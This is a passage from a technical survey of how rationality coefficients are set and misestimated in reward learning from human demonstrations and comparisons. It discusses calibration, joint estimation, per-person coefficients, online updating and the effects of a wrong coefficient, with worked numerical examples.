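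The question itself is weak because almost anyone offered identical heating schedules with different payments will take the larger payment. The estimated β will therefore be enormous, and a poor measure of how carefully the same person compares two different schedules. Landolt and colleagues note that any pair of allocations would work in principle, and that they chose identical ones to simplify the analysis. Different allocations with varied payments would probably give a more useful coefficient.

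### Estimating the coefficients and the reward together

A designer who doesn't know the reward can use an estimate instead. The designer fixes β_C at 1, guesses β_D, fits the reward weights w to all the data, solves the calibration equation for β_D as if w were the assigned reward, and repeats the last two steps. No step lowers the likelihood. Something has to set the scale, but instead of fixing β_C, the designer could fix the length of w or put a prior on it.

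Fitting the reward weights w and the rationality coefficients together can go badly wrong with little data. Suppose a reward is linear in four features and someone answers five comparisons by tossing a coin. As long as every four of the feature-difference vectors are linearly independent, 30 of the 32 possible sets of answers agree perfectly with some reward function. With the length of w fixed at 1, the fit to any of those 30 keeps improving as β_C grows, so random answers have a 94% chance of appearing perfectly rational. The chance falls to 25% with 10 comparisons and 0.2% with 20.

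Ghosal and colleagues mention the alternative of fitting β after averaging the likelihood over possible rewards. A perfect fit then counts only in proportion to the share of reward functions that achieve it. A designer who wants to learn the reward can average over β instead. Baur and colleagues suggest this for MAVRL, with priors that reflect plausible behaviour, but their experiments use fixed values of β.

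The earlier two-option example shows the effect of averaging. In it, 9 of 10 demonstrations and 60 of 100 comparisons favour A. The reward gap estimated from the comparisons alone is 0.41, with a standard error of about 0.20. Suppose the designer considers five values of β_D equally likely before seeing the data.

| β_D | Probability after seeing the data | Average reward gap at this β_D |
|---|---|---|
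| 0.5 | 4% | 0.48 |
| 1 | 7% | 0.52 |
| 2 | 21% | 0.54 |
| 5 | 44% | 0.44 |
| 10 | 25% | 0.30 |

The gap averaged over all five values is 0.43, so the demonstrations hardly change it. A designer who had ruled out values above 2 would get 0.53. Choosing a prior on β_D therefore still means deciding how much to trust demonstrations, though the data can now partly correct that decision.

For a worked system, Beliaev and Pedarsani (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, estimate one reward and a separate coefficient for each demonstrator. Their method, IRLEED, assumes that demonstrator i has coefficient βᵢ and pursues the weights θ + εᵢ, where θ is the true reward and εᵢ is that person's bias. If f̃ᵢ is the average of the features in the person's demonstrations and f̄ᵢ is the model's prediction of it, the gradients of the log-likelihood are

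- for θ: Σᵢ βᵢ (f̃ᵢ − f̄ᵢ)
- for εᵢ: βᵢ (f̃ᵢ − f̄ᵢ)
- for βᵢ: (θ + εᵢ) · (f̃ᵢ − f̄ᵢ).

The first is the usual update to the weights, in which a person with a higher βᵢ has more influence. The last is the calibration equation with an estimated reward. If a person's demonstrations earn less reward than the model predicts, their βᵢ falls.

The likelihood depends only on the products βᵢ(θ + εᵢ). With five demonstrators and four features, the data can determine 20 numbers, but the model has 29 parameters. For example, θ could be zero, with each person's behavior explained entirely by their own bias εᵢ. Beliaev and Pedarsani prevent this by penalizing large εᵢ.

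In the linear version, that penalty can't fix the scale. Dividing θ and every εᵢ by 10 and multiplying every βᵢ by 10 leaves the likelihood unchanged and makes a squared penalty a hundred times smaller, so scaling up the coefficients this way always improves the objective as written. The gridworld experiments updated εᵢ and βᵢ only twice, so the starting values probably kept them in a sensible range. Setting one person's β to 1 would be a cleaner way to fix the scale.

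IRLEED still produced better policies than methods that treat all demonstrators alike. In gridworlds with five simulated demonstrators, the average improvement was 30.3% across 121 combinations of noise and bias. The improvement was largest when demonstrators were precise but biased, which suggests much of it came from estimating εᵢ. In a LunarLander test where demonstrators differed only in noise, IRLEED scored 1.18 times as high as the best demonstrator, compared with 1.05 times for the same algorithm without the personal parameters. These results support modelling people separately, but a good policy doesn't prove the estimated coefficients were accurate.

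### Separate coefficients for each person

Repeated questions can measure a person's consistency without anyone knowing the right answers. If someone picks the better option with probability p, two independent answers to the same question agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². If the answers agree 90% of the time, p is about 95%, so β times the reward gap is about 2.9. However, someone who remembers their first answer will look more rational than they are, because their answers aren't independent.

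Measuring how often different people agree avoids the memory problem. For two people who pick the better option with probabilities p₁ and p₂, twice their rate of agreement minus one equals (2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1). Three people give three such equations. Suppose the first and second agree on 74% of questions, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%. If the questions are equally hard and each person does better than chance, they pick the better option 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, respectively. The log-odds are 2.20, 1.39 and 0.85, so the first person's coefficient is about 2.6 times the third's.

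The calculation treats every disagreement as noise, so people with different values will appear careless and people who share a misunderstanding will appear reliable. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) points out that several language-model projects assumed a single teacher despite finding disagreement rates of 23% to 37%. If all of that disagreement were noise among equally rational people answering equally hard questions, β times the reward gap would be between 1.1 and 1.9. If some of it came from real differences in values, each person would be more consistent than those figures imply.

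Research on choosing among teachers often assumes that the learner knows each teacher's coefficient β in advance, as *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) does. The later work on active teacher selection calls this assumption unrealistic and includes a procedure for estimating β from preference data.

*Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev, Shih and colleagues, 2022) lets a demonstrator's skill vary from one state to another. Its method, ILEED, learns a policy instead of a reward, and its measure of skill is not a rationality coefficient. When the actions are discrete, a demonstrator with expertise ρ follows the best policy with probability ρ and otherwise picks an action at random, so a disastrous mistake is as likely as a trivial one. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator would make worse mistakes less often.

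ILEED requires a record of who gave each demonstration but not of how good anyone is. It beat competing methods in 21 of 23 settings, by 7% on average, on tasks that included robot control and chess endgames. Its estimates face a version of the scale problem. If every demonstrator picks action A over action B 75% of the time, they could be experts following a policy that picks A 75% of the time, or they could have an expertise of 0.5 and be following a policy that always picks A. Beliaev and colleagues prove that the best policy is recoverable if the skills each state requires are known and overlap enough between states. Expertise in one state then constrains expertise in others, so the model can't fit a wrong policy by lowering expertise in a single state.

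Estimating β separately for each person also takes a lot of data. With twenty comparisons per person, the error in each β is at least a third of its value, even when the reward is known. A designer with many raters and few answers from each would do better to assume that the coefficients come from a common distribution, which pulls extreme estimates towards the average.

### Updating the coefficient during a task

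The methods so far treat β as constant. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier work on learning people's suboptimality assumes that they follow a fixed policy. Someone learning to steer a robot arm violates this assumption because their demonstrations improve with practice. Answers to comparisons can also get noisier when people tire, as in the Dutch rail survey, so β_D/β_C can change substantially within one session.

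Robots that move near people already update β in real time. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (2018) treats β as "model confidence" and not as a measure of the person's actual rationality. If a pedestrian stops moving as the model predicts, the estimated β falls, the predictions spread out and the robot plans more cautiously. *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022) updates the robot's belief about β after each observed action with Bayes' rule:

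new probability of β ∝ old probability of β × P(observed action | β).

According to the paper, restricting β to discrete values can make the predictions change sharply, but two values are enough to show how the rule works. Suppose β is either 1 or 5, the person's possible actions are worth 2, 1 and 0, and the robot starts with a 90% probability that β = 5. The person then takes the middle action, which has a probability of 24.5% if β = 1 but only 0.7% if β = 5. The probability that β = 5 drops to 20%, and the person would have to choose the best action nine times to bring it back to 90%.

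A long run of predictable behaviour can make this rule slow to react. Starting from even odds, if the person chose the best action 100 times, the high value would become so probable that it would take about 11 middle actions to return to even odds. Giving less weight to older observations solves this, but the designer then has to choose how quickly the weight falls with age. The designer also has to choose the low value, which the 2022 paper sets according to how wide a range of human actions the robot should guard against when confidence is low.

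For collision avoidance, it hardly matters why a prediction failed. If a pedestrian steps around a puddle that the robot can't see, the pedestrian is behaving sensibly, but the robot should still keep its distance. The reason matters in reward learning because people's behaviour will look irrational if the learned reward is wrong. An algorithm that responds by lowering β will give less weight to the evidence that could correct the reward. A reward learner that updates β online should therefore update its beliefs about the reward at the same time, so that a surprising action can change either estimate.

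### Tuning on held-out feedback or task performance

Designers can also tune the coefficients by trying several values and keeping those that work best. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, do this for a robot arm that learns from two rounds of demonstrations. In the second round, the robot asks people to attend to features that the first round seems to have neglected. The researchers use a high coefficient for features that the person probably attended to and a low one for the rest, and they tuned both values on held-out simulated feedback.

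The result therefore depends on how the demonstrators were simulated. They ignored neglected features completely, but Merker and colleagues acknowledge that real people may only give these features less priority. If so, the tuned coefficient may be too low, and the method would discard useful evidence from real demonstrations.

With real feedback, a designer can fit the reward on part of the data and check how well it predicts the rest. The check should use the probability given to each held-out choice, because the percentage of comparisons predicted correctly doesn't depend on the size of the reward gaps. The held-out data also have to include both demonstrations and comparisons, because otherwise β_D is tuned only to help predict comparisons. Even then, held-out data can't correct the ratio of the coefficients when the two sources share no features.

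Tuning for task performance instead can favour very different coefficients. Suppose people want an autonomous car to drive more slowly than they do themselves. Their demonstrations keep to the lane in 95% of lane choices and take the faster option in 90% of speed choices. In comparisons, they favour keeping to the lane 73% of the time and the faster option 38% of the time. Suppose also that the data are plentiful and split equally among these four kinds of choice, and that β_C = 1.

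| β_D | Weight on lane-keeping | Weight on speed | Average log-likelihood of held-out choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | −0.50 | −0.658 |
| 1 | 1.66 | 0.57 | −0.546 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.50 | −0.479 |
| 7 | 0.48 | 0.28 | −0.469 |
| 20 | 0.16 | 0.11 | −0.473 |

Tuning on held-out feedback gives a β_D of about 7, because the demonstrations are very consistent. But the learned reward is then higher for fast driving, which passengers don't want. The weight on speed is negative only when β_D is below 0.31, so tuning on passengers' satisfaction would give a value in that range. This lower value is a worse description of how consistently people drive, but it better reflects how informative their driving is about what they want from the car.

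The two targets can disagree even without such a bias, because performance depends only on which behaviour the reward ranks highest. In one of Baur and colleagues' gridworlds, two combinations of feedback types recovered the reward about equally well, with distances of 0.380 and 0.383 from the true reward, but the policies scored 82.3 and 100. The distance ignores differences that never affect the best behaviour. Many coefficients can also lead to the same best behaviour in the test task. Performance then can't be used to choose between them, and the one chosen may do badly in the next task.

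Measuring task performance also requires a way to score the final behaviour. In simulation, the designer can use the true reward. With real people, the designer has to ask them to judge the results, and those judgements are noisy feedback with their own rationality coefficient.

| Method | Data needed | Main assumptions | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Feedback on a reward that people are told | People pursue it as they pursue their own | Artificially easy questions make β too high |
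| Joint maximum likelihood | Demonstrations and comparisons with shared features | One reward governs both; something fixes the scale | With little data, random answers look perfectly rational |
| Averaging over β | The same, plus a prior on β | The prior covers the true value | The prior decides the balance when the data are weak |
| Agreement and repeated questions | Several answers to each question, with raters identified | Errors are independent and values are shared | Differences in values look like carelessness |
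| Online updating | A stream of recent actions | The current reward estimate is roughly right | A wrong reward lowers β and protects itself from correction |
| Tuning on held-out feedback | Spare feedback from both sources | Predicting choices well means learning the right reward | Consistent but misleading demonstrations get a high β_D |
| Tuning on task performance | A trusted score for final behaviour | Test tasks resemble later ones | The value suits the test task and not the person |

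## What a wrong coefficient does to the learned reward

Every way of setting a rationality coefficient leaves some error. The harm to the learned reward depends on the size of that error, the amount of data, and the number of sources. With one source and plenty of data, a coefficient that is ten times too high may do no harm, but with only five answers it can spoil the learned reward. With two sources, it can distort the reward however much data there is.

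### Too high and too low in a gridworld

Ghosal and colleagues tested the one-source case in 10-by-10 gridworlds where each tile has one of four colours and the bottom-right corner is the goal. A reward function gives each colour a value, and the four values form a vector of length 1. A simulated person gave five pieces of feedback, all of the same type. The learner updated its belief over 1,000 candidate reward functions, averaged them, and planned for the average. The researchers varied the person's true β and compared three learners: one assumed β = 1, one used a value fitted during calibration, and one knew the true value.

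Ghosal and colleagues measured regret on a scale where 0 means the robot does as well as it would with the true reward, and 1 means it does no better than acting at random. When the person was so noisy that the default β of 1 was too high, the default learner had much higher regret than the other two learners, which were almost indistinguishable. When a β of 1 was too low, the default learner did about as well as the other two. Ghosal and colleagues conclude that a designer without a good estimate of β should err on the low side. In a further test, the demonstrators were short-sighted as well as noisy. Lowering the default learner's β from 1 to 0.5 brought its performance closer to the others', and raising it to 5 made its performance worse.

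Underestimating β looked less harmless on a second measure, the squared distance between the learned and true colour values, on which the default learner then did worse than the others. Ghosal and colleagues attribute this to constant shifts, because adding the same number to every colour's value can leave behaviour unchanged. Shrinkage seems a more likely cause. A learner that assumes a low β ends up with a broad belief, so its estimate averages many different vectors of length 1 and is therefore short. An estimate with the right direction but a length of 0.3 has a squared error of 0.49, compared with 0.27 for a full-length estimate that points 30 degrees away from the truth.

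Shrinking a reward function doesn't change which path is best, so it doesn't affect regret. The reward's scale would matter if a designer later added a term in fixed units, such as a penalty for energy use, because that term would outweigh the shrunken reward.

### Three propositions about erring low

Ghosal and colleagues support their advice with three propositions. There is something right in each, but none of them holds in general.

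The first is that if the person never errs, the true reward function is a best fit to the feedback at any assumed β. This would make it safe to underestimate β for such a person. The proof starts from the fact that the chosen option has at least as much true reward as any alternative. It then assumes that no other reward function gives the chosen option more reward, which doesn't follow, and it drops the normaliser from the likelihood.

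A single comparison disproves the claim. Suppose the true weights are (0.6, 0.8) and the chosen trajectory has one more unit of the first feature than the rejected one and the same amount of the second. The true reward gap is 0.6, so the choice has probability σ(0.6β) under the true weights. The weights (1, 0) have the same length but give the choice a higher probability, σ(β), at every positive β. At β = 1, the two probabilities are 65% and 73%.

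The claim does hold in one useful case, when someone who always picks the better option answers a very large number of comparisons and the feature differences point evenly in all directions. Then, among weights of length 1, the true ones fit best at any positive β, because the errors from individual questions cancel.

The second proposition is that a higher β makes the learner more confident. Confidence need not rise steadily, as the earlier example with gaps of 1 and 3 showed, but assuming too high a β can make the learner overconfident. Suppose either A or B is better by a known amount, and the learner starts with even odds. The person is careless, with β times the gap equal to 0.2, and picks A three times in a row. The learner should now be 65% sure that A is better, but if it assumes a β ten times too high, it will be 99.8% sure.

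Both learners would choose A over B, so the difference matters only when they can do something else, such as take a safe third option or ask another question. Underestimating β also causes a problem, because the learner then needs more answers than it should to become confident. If β times the gap is really 2, a learner that assumes the correct value is more than 90% sure after two agreeing answers, while one that assumes 0.2 needs eleven.

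According to the third proposition, when a person makes a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. The proof shows only that the likelihood stays below a bound that falls exponentially. The likelihood itself rises with β as long as the choice earns more than a Boltzmann-rational person would earn on average at that β. For example, a person might choose among a hundred routes, one worth 2, one worth 1 and the rest worth 0. If they take the route worth 1, the probability of that choice under the true reward is 1% at β = 0, 4.8% at β = 2.3 and 0.7% at β = 5. A good but imperfect demonstration is therefore strong evidence against a very low β as well as a very high one.

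When a person picks the worse of two options, raising β always lowers the likelihood of that choice under the true reward function. This is harmful only if the likelihood falls less under rival reward functions, because Bayesian updating depends on the ratio of the likelihoods. At a high β, a rival that clearly ranks the mistaken choice first gives it a probability near 1, while the true reward function gives it a probability near 0. One mistake can then outweigh many correct choices that both reward functions explain equally well.

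### Unlimited data from one source

The asymmetry between high and low coefficients can disappear when data are plentiful. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) asked which errors in a model of behaviour still allow a learner to recover a good reward function. They assumed unlimited demonstrations and the step-by-step Boltzmann model. They counted a learned reward as correct if it ranks all policies, which are rules that give the probability of each action in each state, in the same order as the true reward.

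They proved that a learner using the Boltzmann model passes this test with any positive finite β, however wrong, but fails under any other kind of departure from the model. Because data from a single source determine only the product of β and the reward, a learner that assumes β = 10 when the true value is 1 learns a reward a tenth of the right size. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, confirm that the error only multiplies the learned reward by a positive number. They also prove the corresponding result for maximum causal entropy, a related model in which people value unpredictable behaviour for its own sake and the coefficient is the weight they give it.

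Skalse and Abate give a reason to expect something similar from other models of behaviour. If a model's predictions change smoothly with the reward, shrinking any reward towards zero brings the predictions towards those for a reward of zero. If the predictions also don't depend on the reward's size, shrinking it can't change them, so the model must predict the same behaviour for every reward function. A useful smooth model therefore has to respond to the reward's size, and rescaling the reward can often compensate for an error in how strongly the model responds.

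An infinite β is an exception. Skalse and Abate found that the model of perfectly optimal behaviour tolerates no misspecification, even if the learned reward only has to produce the correct optimal policies. This is a reason to be cautious about the hard constraints that Jeon and colleagues used in their experiments on combining feedback.

The theorem also requires the same true β in every state. Suppose a demonstrator has a β of 5 in familiar rooms and 0.5 in unfamiliar ones, and a mistake loses one unit of reward in a familiar room and two in an unfamiliar one. The log-odds of choosing correctly are then 5 and 1, so a learner that assumes β = 1 throughout infers that a mistake in a familiar room loses five times as much reward as one in an unfamiliar room, when it loses half as much. A weaker theorem from the 2022 paper still applies. If the demonstrator takes the best action more often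 than any other in every state, the learned reward has the right best policies. But a robot that can avoid only one of the two mistakes will avoid the one in the familiar room, even though the other loses more reward.

Errors about planning do more harm to the learned reward than errors about β. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) shows that, for the standard models, even a nearly correct discount factor does not guarantee a roughly correct ranking of policies, contrary to what Skalse and Abate supposed in 2022. These are worst-case results, so a small error in discounting may do little harm for many individual rewards. They still suggest that a designer with one source and a lot of data should spend more effort on modeling how the person plans than on the value of β.

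### Small samples and fixed lengths

Ghosal and colleagues found that a wrong β can seriously harm reward learning. This is consistent with the theorem because their tests don't meet its conditions. Their learner had only five items of feedback and considered only reward functions of length 1. The bonus for unpredictable behaviour in their demonstration formula also prevents rescaling the reward from fully offsetting a wrong β.

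When the sample is small, the prior on the weights affects the result. If the prior is Gaussian and centred on zero, assuming a β that is k times too high has the same effect on the direction of the learned weights as keeping the right β and multiplying the prior's standard deviation by k, because the likelihood depends only on β times w. A β ten times too high makes the prior's penalty on large weights a hundred times too weak, so the fit follows the person's mistakes too closely, while a β ten times too low makes the penalty a hundred times too strong and shrinks the weights towards zero. As data accumulate, the prior matters less and the result approaches the theorem's conclusion.

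Strong shrinkage is often the smaller problem, which fits what Ghosal and colleagues found. Their gridworlds suited strong shrinkage, because they sampled the questions at random and no colour was special. If the data are much more informative about some features than others, a strong penalty changes the direction of the weights as well as their length. This happened to the earlier delivery robot under a Gaussian prior. Lowering both coefficients from 1 to 0.1 reversed its priorities, while raising both to 10 did not, so in that example setting them too low is clearly worse than setting them too high.

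A low β can also hurt when the prior favours a particular reward, because the learner then stays close to that reward whatever feedback people give. This problem doesn't arise when the prior favours no particular reward.

Fixing the length of the weights creates a different problem that more data cannot solve. In the table, the true weights are again (0.6, 0.8) and the person's true β is 1. The learner must choose weights of length 1 and sees unlimited comparisons. In half of the comparisons, the trajectories differ only by one unit of the first feature, and in the other half they differ only by one unit of the second.

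| Assumed β | Learned weights | First weight / second weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (0.61, 0.79) | 0.77 |
| 0.5 | (0.61, 0.79) | 0.76 |
| 1 | (0.60, 0.80) | 0.75 |
| 2 | (0.53, 0.85) | 0.62 |
| 5 | (0.17, 0.99) | 0.17 |
| 10 | (0.07, 1.00) | 0.07 |

Underestimating β tenfold barely changes the learned reward, but overestimating it tenfold almost removes the first feature. The person goes against the first feature in 35% of the relevant answers and against the second in 31%. At β = 10, the model gives such answers almost no probability wherever the weight is large, so fitting favors a small sum of the two weights. Among nonnegative weight vectors of length 1, the sum is smallest when one weight is zero, and the first weight shrinks toward zero because more answers contradict its feature. Without the fixed length, the fit would have given (0.06, 0.08), which has the right direction.

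Skalse and Abate allow for learners that consider only some reward functions, and most of their results carry over to this case. However, they require that some permitted reward function can reproduce the person's behaviour under the learner's model. A fixed length combined with a wrong β generally violates this requirement, because it rules out the rescaled reward that would compensate for the wrong β.

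The choice of questions also affects the learned reward. If their feature differences pointed evenly in all directions, the learned direction would be correct in every row of the table, because the normaliser's part of the log-likelihood would depend only on the length of the weights and could not favour any direction. A designer who holds that length fixed can therefore reduce the damage from a high β by asking a wide range of questions, including ones that trade features off against each other.

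### Two sources and no safe direction

The advice to err low doesn't help a designer choose the ratio β_D/β_C. When neither a prior nor a fixed length limits the weights, the coefficients affect their direction only through this ratio. Halving β_D out of caution about demonstrations therefore gives the same direction as doubling β_C out of confidence in comparisons.

Suppose a reward has three features, and the true values of their weights and of β_D and β_C are all 1. Demonstrations provide unlimited choices about the first feature, comparisons provide unlimited choices about the third, and both provide the same number of choices about the second. For each feature, people choose the option with one more unit of it 73% of the time. The designer sets β_C correctly and varies β_D.

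| Assumed β_D | Feature seen only in demonstrations | Feature seen in both | Feature seen only in comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.00 | 1.11 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 1.22 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 1.00 |

When β_D is ten times too low (top row), the learned reward values the demonstration-only feature at ten times the comparison-only feature, and when β_D is ten times too high (bottom row), the ratio is reversed. A robot using the top row's reward would refuse to give up one unit of the demonstration-only feature for nine units of the comparison-only feature, although the trade would gain eight units of true reward. A robot using the bottom row's reward would refuse the same trade with the features swapped. The designer can't tell which error is safer without knowing which feature is more important to protect.

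By contrast, the weight of the feature that both sources cover stays close to the value implied by whichever source has the higher assumed coefficient. Lowering β_D therefore reduces the demonstrations' influence on features that comparisons also cover, as a cautious designer would want, but it also inflates the weights of features that only demonstrations cover.

A wrong β rescales every reward function in its source's feasible set (as defined by Lazzati and Metelli). This is harmless with only one set, but two sets rescaled by different factors no longer intersect at the true reward. More data only makes the learner more confident in the wrong trade-off.

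With two sources, it is better to choose the geometric mean of the lowest and highest plausible ratios than to err low. If a designer knows only that β_D/β_C lies between 1 and 16, choosing 4 limits the error in any trade-off between source-specific features to a factor of four, while choosing 1, the lowest value, risks a factor of sixteen. Using a single default for every feedback type can cause a much larger error. In one set of simulations, Ghosal and colleagues gave people a true β of 0.1 for demonstrations and 10 for comparisons. The usual default of 1 for both makes each coefficient wrong by a factor of ten and the ratio wrong by a factor of a hundred.

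### Overrated feedback in MAVRL

Baur and colleagues tested what happens to MAVRL when one of its feedback types is much noisier than the model assumes. For comparisons, they generated answers with a β of 0.01 while the model assumed 5. For demonstrations, they used 0.1 while the model assumed 10. They also corrupted the ratings and the stop signals. They ran all the tests in three gridworlds, with the same amount of each feedback type as in the main experiments. The scores below are averages over ten runs, on the same scale as before, where a random policy scores 0. The last row shows scores from the main experiments for reference.

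| Feedback used by the model | Cliff | Sparse | Trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four types, none corrupted | 100.0 | 100.0 | 95.3 |
| All four, comparisons corrupted | 90.3 | 90.0 | 91.9 |
| All four, demonstrations corrupted | 38.1 | 50.0 | 73.0 |
| All four, everything corrupted | 43.2 | 50.0 | 53.8 |
| Clean comparisons and ratings only | 91.9 | 82.3 | 90.0 |

The model kept at least 90% of its score when the comparisons were corrupted. When the demonstrations were corrupted, it kept 77% in the trap maze, 50% in the sparse-reward maze and only 38% in the cliff maze. In the sparse-reward and cliff mazes, corrupting everything was about as bad as corrupting the demonstrations alone. The standard errors for the runs with corrupted demonstrations are large, between 9 and 17 points, but in the cliff maze the difference between corrupting demonstrations and corrupting comparisons is too big to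 be chance. Baur and colleagues conclude that joint learning compensates for most kinds of corruption and that demonstrations are the structural weak point.

These tests combine two effects, because making the feedback noisier removes information and not telling the model about the noise leaves it with the wrong β. At a β of 0.01, a person comparing two segments that differ by one unit of average reward picks the better one 50.2% of the time. Unless the reward gaps are very large, the answers are nearly random, and no choice of β could recover much from them. A third condition, in which the model received the same noisy data and the correct β, would have separated the two effects. The difference between that condition and the clean one would have measured the effect of the lost information, and the remaining difference would have measured the effect of the wrong β.

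The last row of the table gives a partial answer. In the cliff maze, a model given only clean comparisons and ratings scored 91.9. Adding clean stop signals and a corrupted demonstration to the same amounts of comparisons and ratings lowered the score to 38.1. The second model had everything the first one had, so missing information can't explain the drop, and most of it must have come from giving the demonstration too much weight. The other two mazes show the same pattern, but the differences are small enough to be noise.

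One overrated demonstration did more harm than 64 overrated comparisons, even though β was off by a factor of 500 for the comparisons and only 100 for the demonstration. One likely reason is that random answers to many questions contradict each other, so their effects on the learned reward partly cancel. The gridworld data contain only one demonstration, so nothing cancels its mistakes. With a β of 0.1 and five possible actions, a demonstrator picks an action that is one unit better than the rest 21.6% of the time, barely more than the 20% expected by chance. Under the assumed β of 10, that probability is 99.98%, so the model treats an almost aimless walk as a series of nearly perfect decisions. If the averaging in the printed objective was in effect, it would have made this worse by giving the one demonstration as much weight as all the comparisons combined.

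Scores under corruption also make the method look somewhat better than it is. A model trained only on near-random comparisons still scored 46.9 in the cliff maze and 43.0 in the trap maze, presumably because a robot can beat a random policy just by avoiding hazards. A model that keeps half its score may therefore have learned very little about the goal.

All the misjudged coefficients in these tests were too high, so the results can't confirm or refute the asymmetry that Ghosal and colleagues found. Testing it would require clean feedback and a model whose β is too low for that feedback.

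### Noise across six feedback types

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) reports a broader set of noise experiments in simulated locomotion tasks such as Half Cheetah. The researchers trained a separate reward model on each of six types of feedback: ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions of groups of similar states and actions, and comparisons between such descriptions. Each model learned from datasets built on 10,000 trajectory segments or 10,000 groups. They then trained an agent on each learned reward.

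They call their noise level β, but unlike with a rationality coefficient, a higher value means noisier feedback. For ratings and comparisons, they added random errors to the underlying rewards, with a spread proportional to the noise level and the range of rewards. A comparison flips when the errors reverse the order of its two segments, so mistakes are most common between segments of similar quality, as they are under the Boltzmann model. Under the paper's rule for converting its bounded errors into Gaussian ones, a person at a noise level of 0.5 is right about 71% of the time when comparing two segments whose rewards differ by a tenth of the range, and almost always right when they differ by half the range.

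As the noise rose, the learned rewards generally became less correlated with the true reward. Ratings and comparisons lost the most correlation. Descriptions were more stable, and demonstrations started with a lower correlation but lost less of it. The agents' performance often held up even when the reward models were much less accurate, and moderate noise sometimes improved performance, particularly with corrections. Metz and colleagues suggest that the noise acts like label smoothing, a technique that makes training labels slightly less certain to discourage overconfident fits. This is plausible because error-free choices keep widening the gaps between learned rewards, and a few contrary answers stop that.

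The researchers also found that how closely a learned reward correlated with the true reward was only weakly related to how well the agent trained on it performed. In the Humanoid task, agents came close to expert performance with rewards that correlated poorly with the true reward, especially rewards learned from demonstrations. Ghosal and colleagues found a similar mismatch between squared error and regret. Both findings give further reason for caution about tuning coefficients on task performance.

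These experiments varied the noise in the data while keeping the learner's coefficient fixed, so their results also mix the effect of lost information with the effect of a wrong coefficient. They added noise to only one feedback type at a time, so they don't examine the ratio of coefficients.

Still, they give some reason to doubt that demonstrations are inherently fragile. Metz and colleagues train on demonstrations by treating each one as better than a trajectory from a random policy. An expert's trajectory usually remains better than a random one after some noise is added, so the label stays correct. They also used a milder kind of noise, disturbing an expert's recorded states and actions instead of using a bad demonstrator. MAVRL, by contrast, treats nearly every action in its single gridworld demonstration as the best one available. The harm from overrating a demonstration therefore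 depends heavily on what the model infers from it and on how many other demonstrations there are to correct it.

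## When people's errors are not random noise

The errors in the previous section came from assuming the wrong amount of random noise. People also make systematic mistakes, such as putting too much weight on the near future, overrating their chances, or overlooking part of a task. A designer can still fit β to such behaviour, and the fitted value may even improve the learned reward, but it no longer measures only noise.

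### One number for every kind of misfit

Calibration picks the β at which a Boltzmann-rational person would earn the same average reward as the real person. The calculation doesn't depend on why the real person fell short. Suppose four people choose between many pairs of options, where one option in each pair scores one unit higher under the designer's reward function. If each person picks the higher-scoring option 73% of the time, each gets a fitted β of 1.

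| Why the person picks the other option 27% of the time | Where a β of 1 predicts badly |
|---|---|
| Random slips | Nowhere, if slips stay equally common |
| Short-sightedness: they always take whatever pays off sooner | If the better option always pays off later, they never pick it |
| Wrong choice set: they sometimes don't know the better option exists | If they can see both options, they always pick the better one |
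| Missing feature: the other option is sometimes quieter, and they care about noise | If both options are equally quiet, they always pick the better one |

Only the first person's β carries over safely to a new task. The others make no random mistakes at all.

As data accumulate, random slips in different directions partly cancel, but a bias pushes the learned reward the same way every time. Suppose someone likes A better than B by one unit but always picks B because of a bias, and the learner starts with even odds on whether A or B is better by one unit. At β = 1, ten choices make the odds about 22,000 to 1 in favour of B. At β = 0.1, the odds are only 2.7 to 1 after ten choices, but they reach 22,000 to 1 after a hundred. A low β therefore delays the wrong conclusion but doesn't prevent it, and this is also true when β is lowered for language-model comparisons that look biased.

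Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, give the example of a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. A noisy-choice model treats the lateness as random error, which gives no way to tell whether the student underestimated the work and wanted to finish earlier, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. Anyone who knows that people usually underestimate how long things take would pick the first explanation. But assuming the wrong bias can be worse than assuming noise. A learner that attributes the lateness to a preference for immediate rewards may infer that the student enjoys writing through the night.

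### Biases that affect only one source

A bias can affect demonstrations and comparisons differently. Ghosal and colleagues point out that a false belief about how the world responds to actions should affect demonstrations, because the demonstrator uses that belief to plan. Someone comparing two finished trajectories can see what happened, so they don't have to predict it.

Suppose a robot can take a safe route worth 0 or a short route beside a ditch. The short route is worth 1 if all goes well and −4 if the robot falls in, which happens 40% of the time, so it is worth −1 on average. A demonstrator who thinks the risk is only 2% values the short route at 0.9 and, with β_D = 2, takes it 86% of the time. If a learner is given the real risk and the correct β_D, and estimates only the value of falling in, the estimate that fits this 86% rate is +0.75. The learner therefore infers that the person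 likes falling into the ditch, when the person actually underestimated the risk.

When the same person compares a run that ended in the ditch with a safe one, they pick the safe one almost every time. With enough of these answers, the learner settles on −4 for the ditch. Every positive β_D then predicts that demonstrators take the short route less than half the time, so the best available β_D is zero. Setting it to zero keeps the false belief from distorting the learned reward, but it also discards everything else in the demonstrations, such as how fast the person likes to move. If nobody compares runs that end in the ditch, the conflict never appears, and the learner keeps the value of +0.75.

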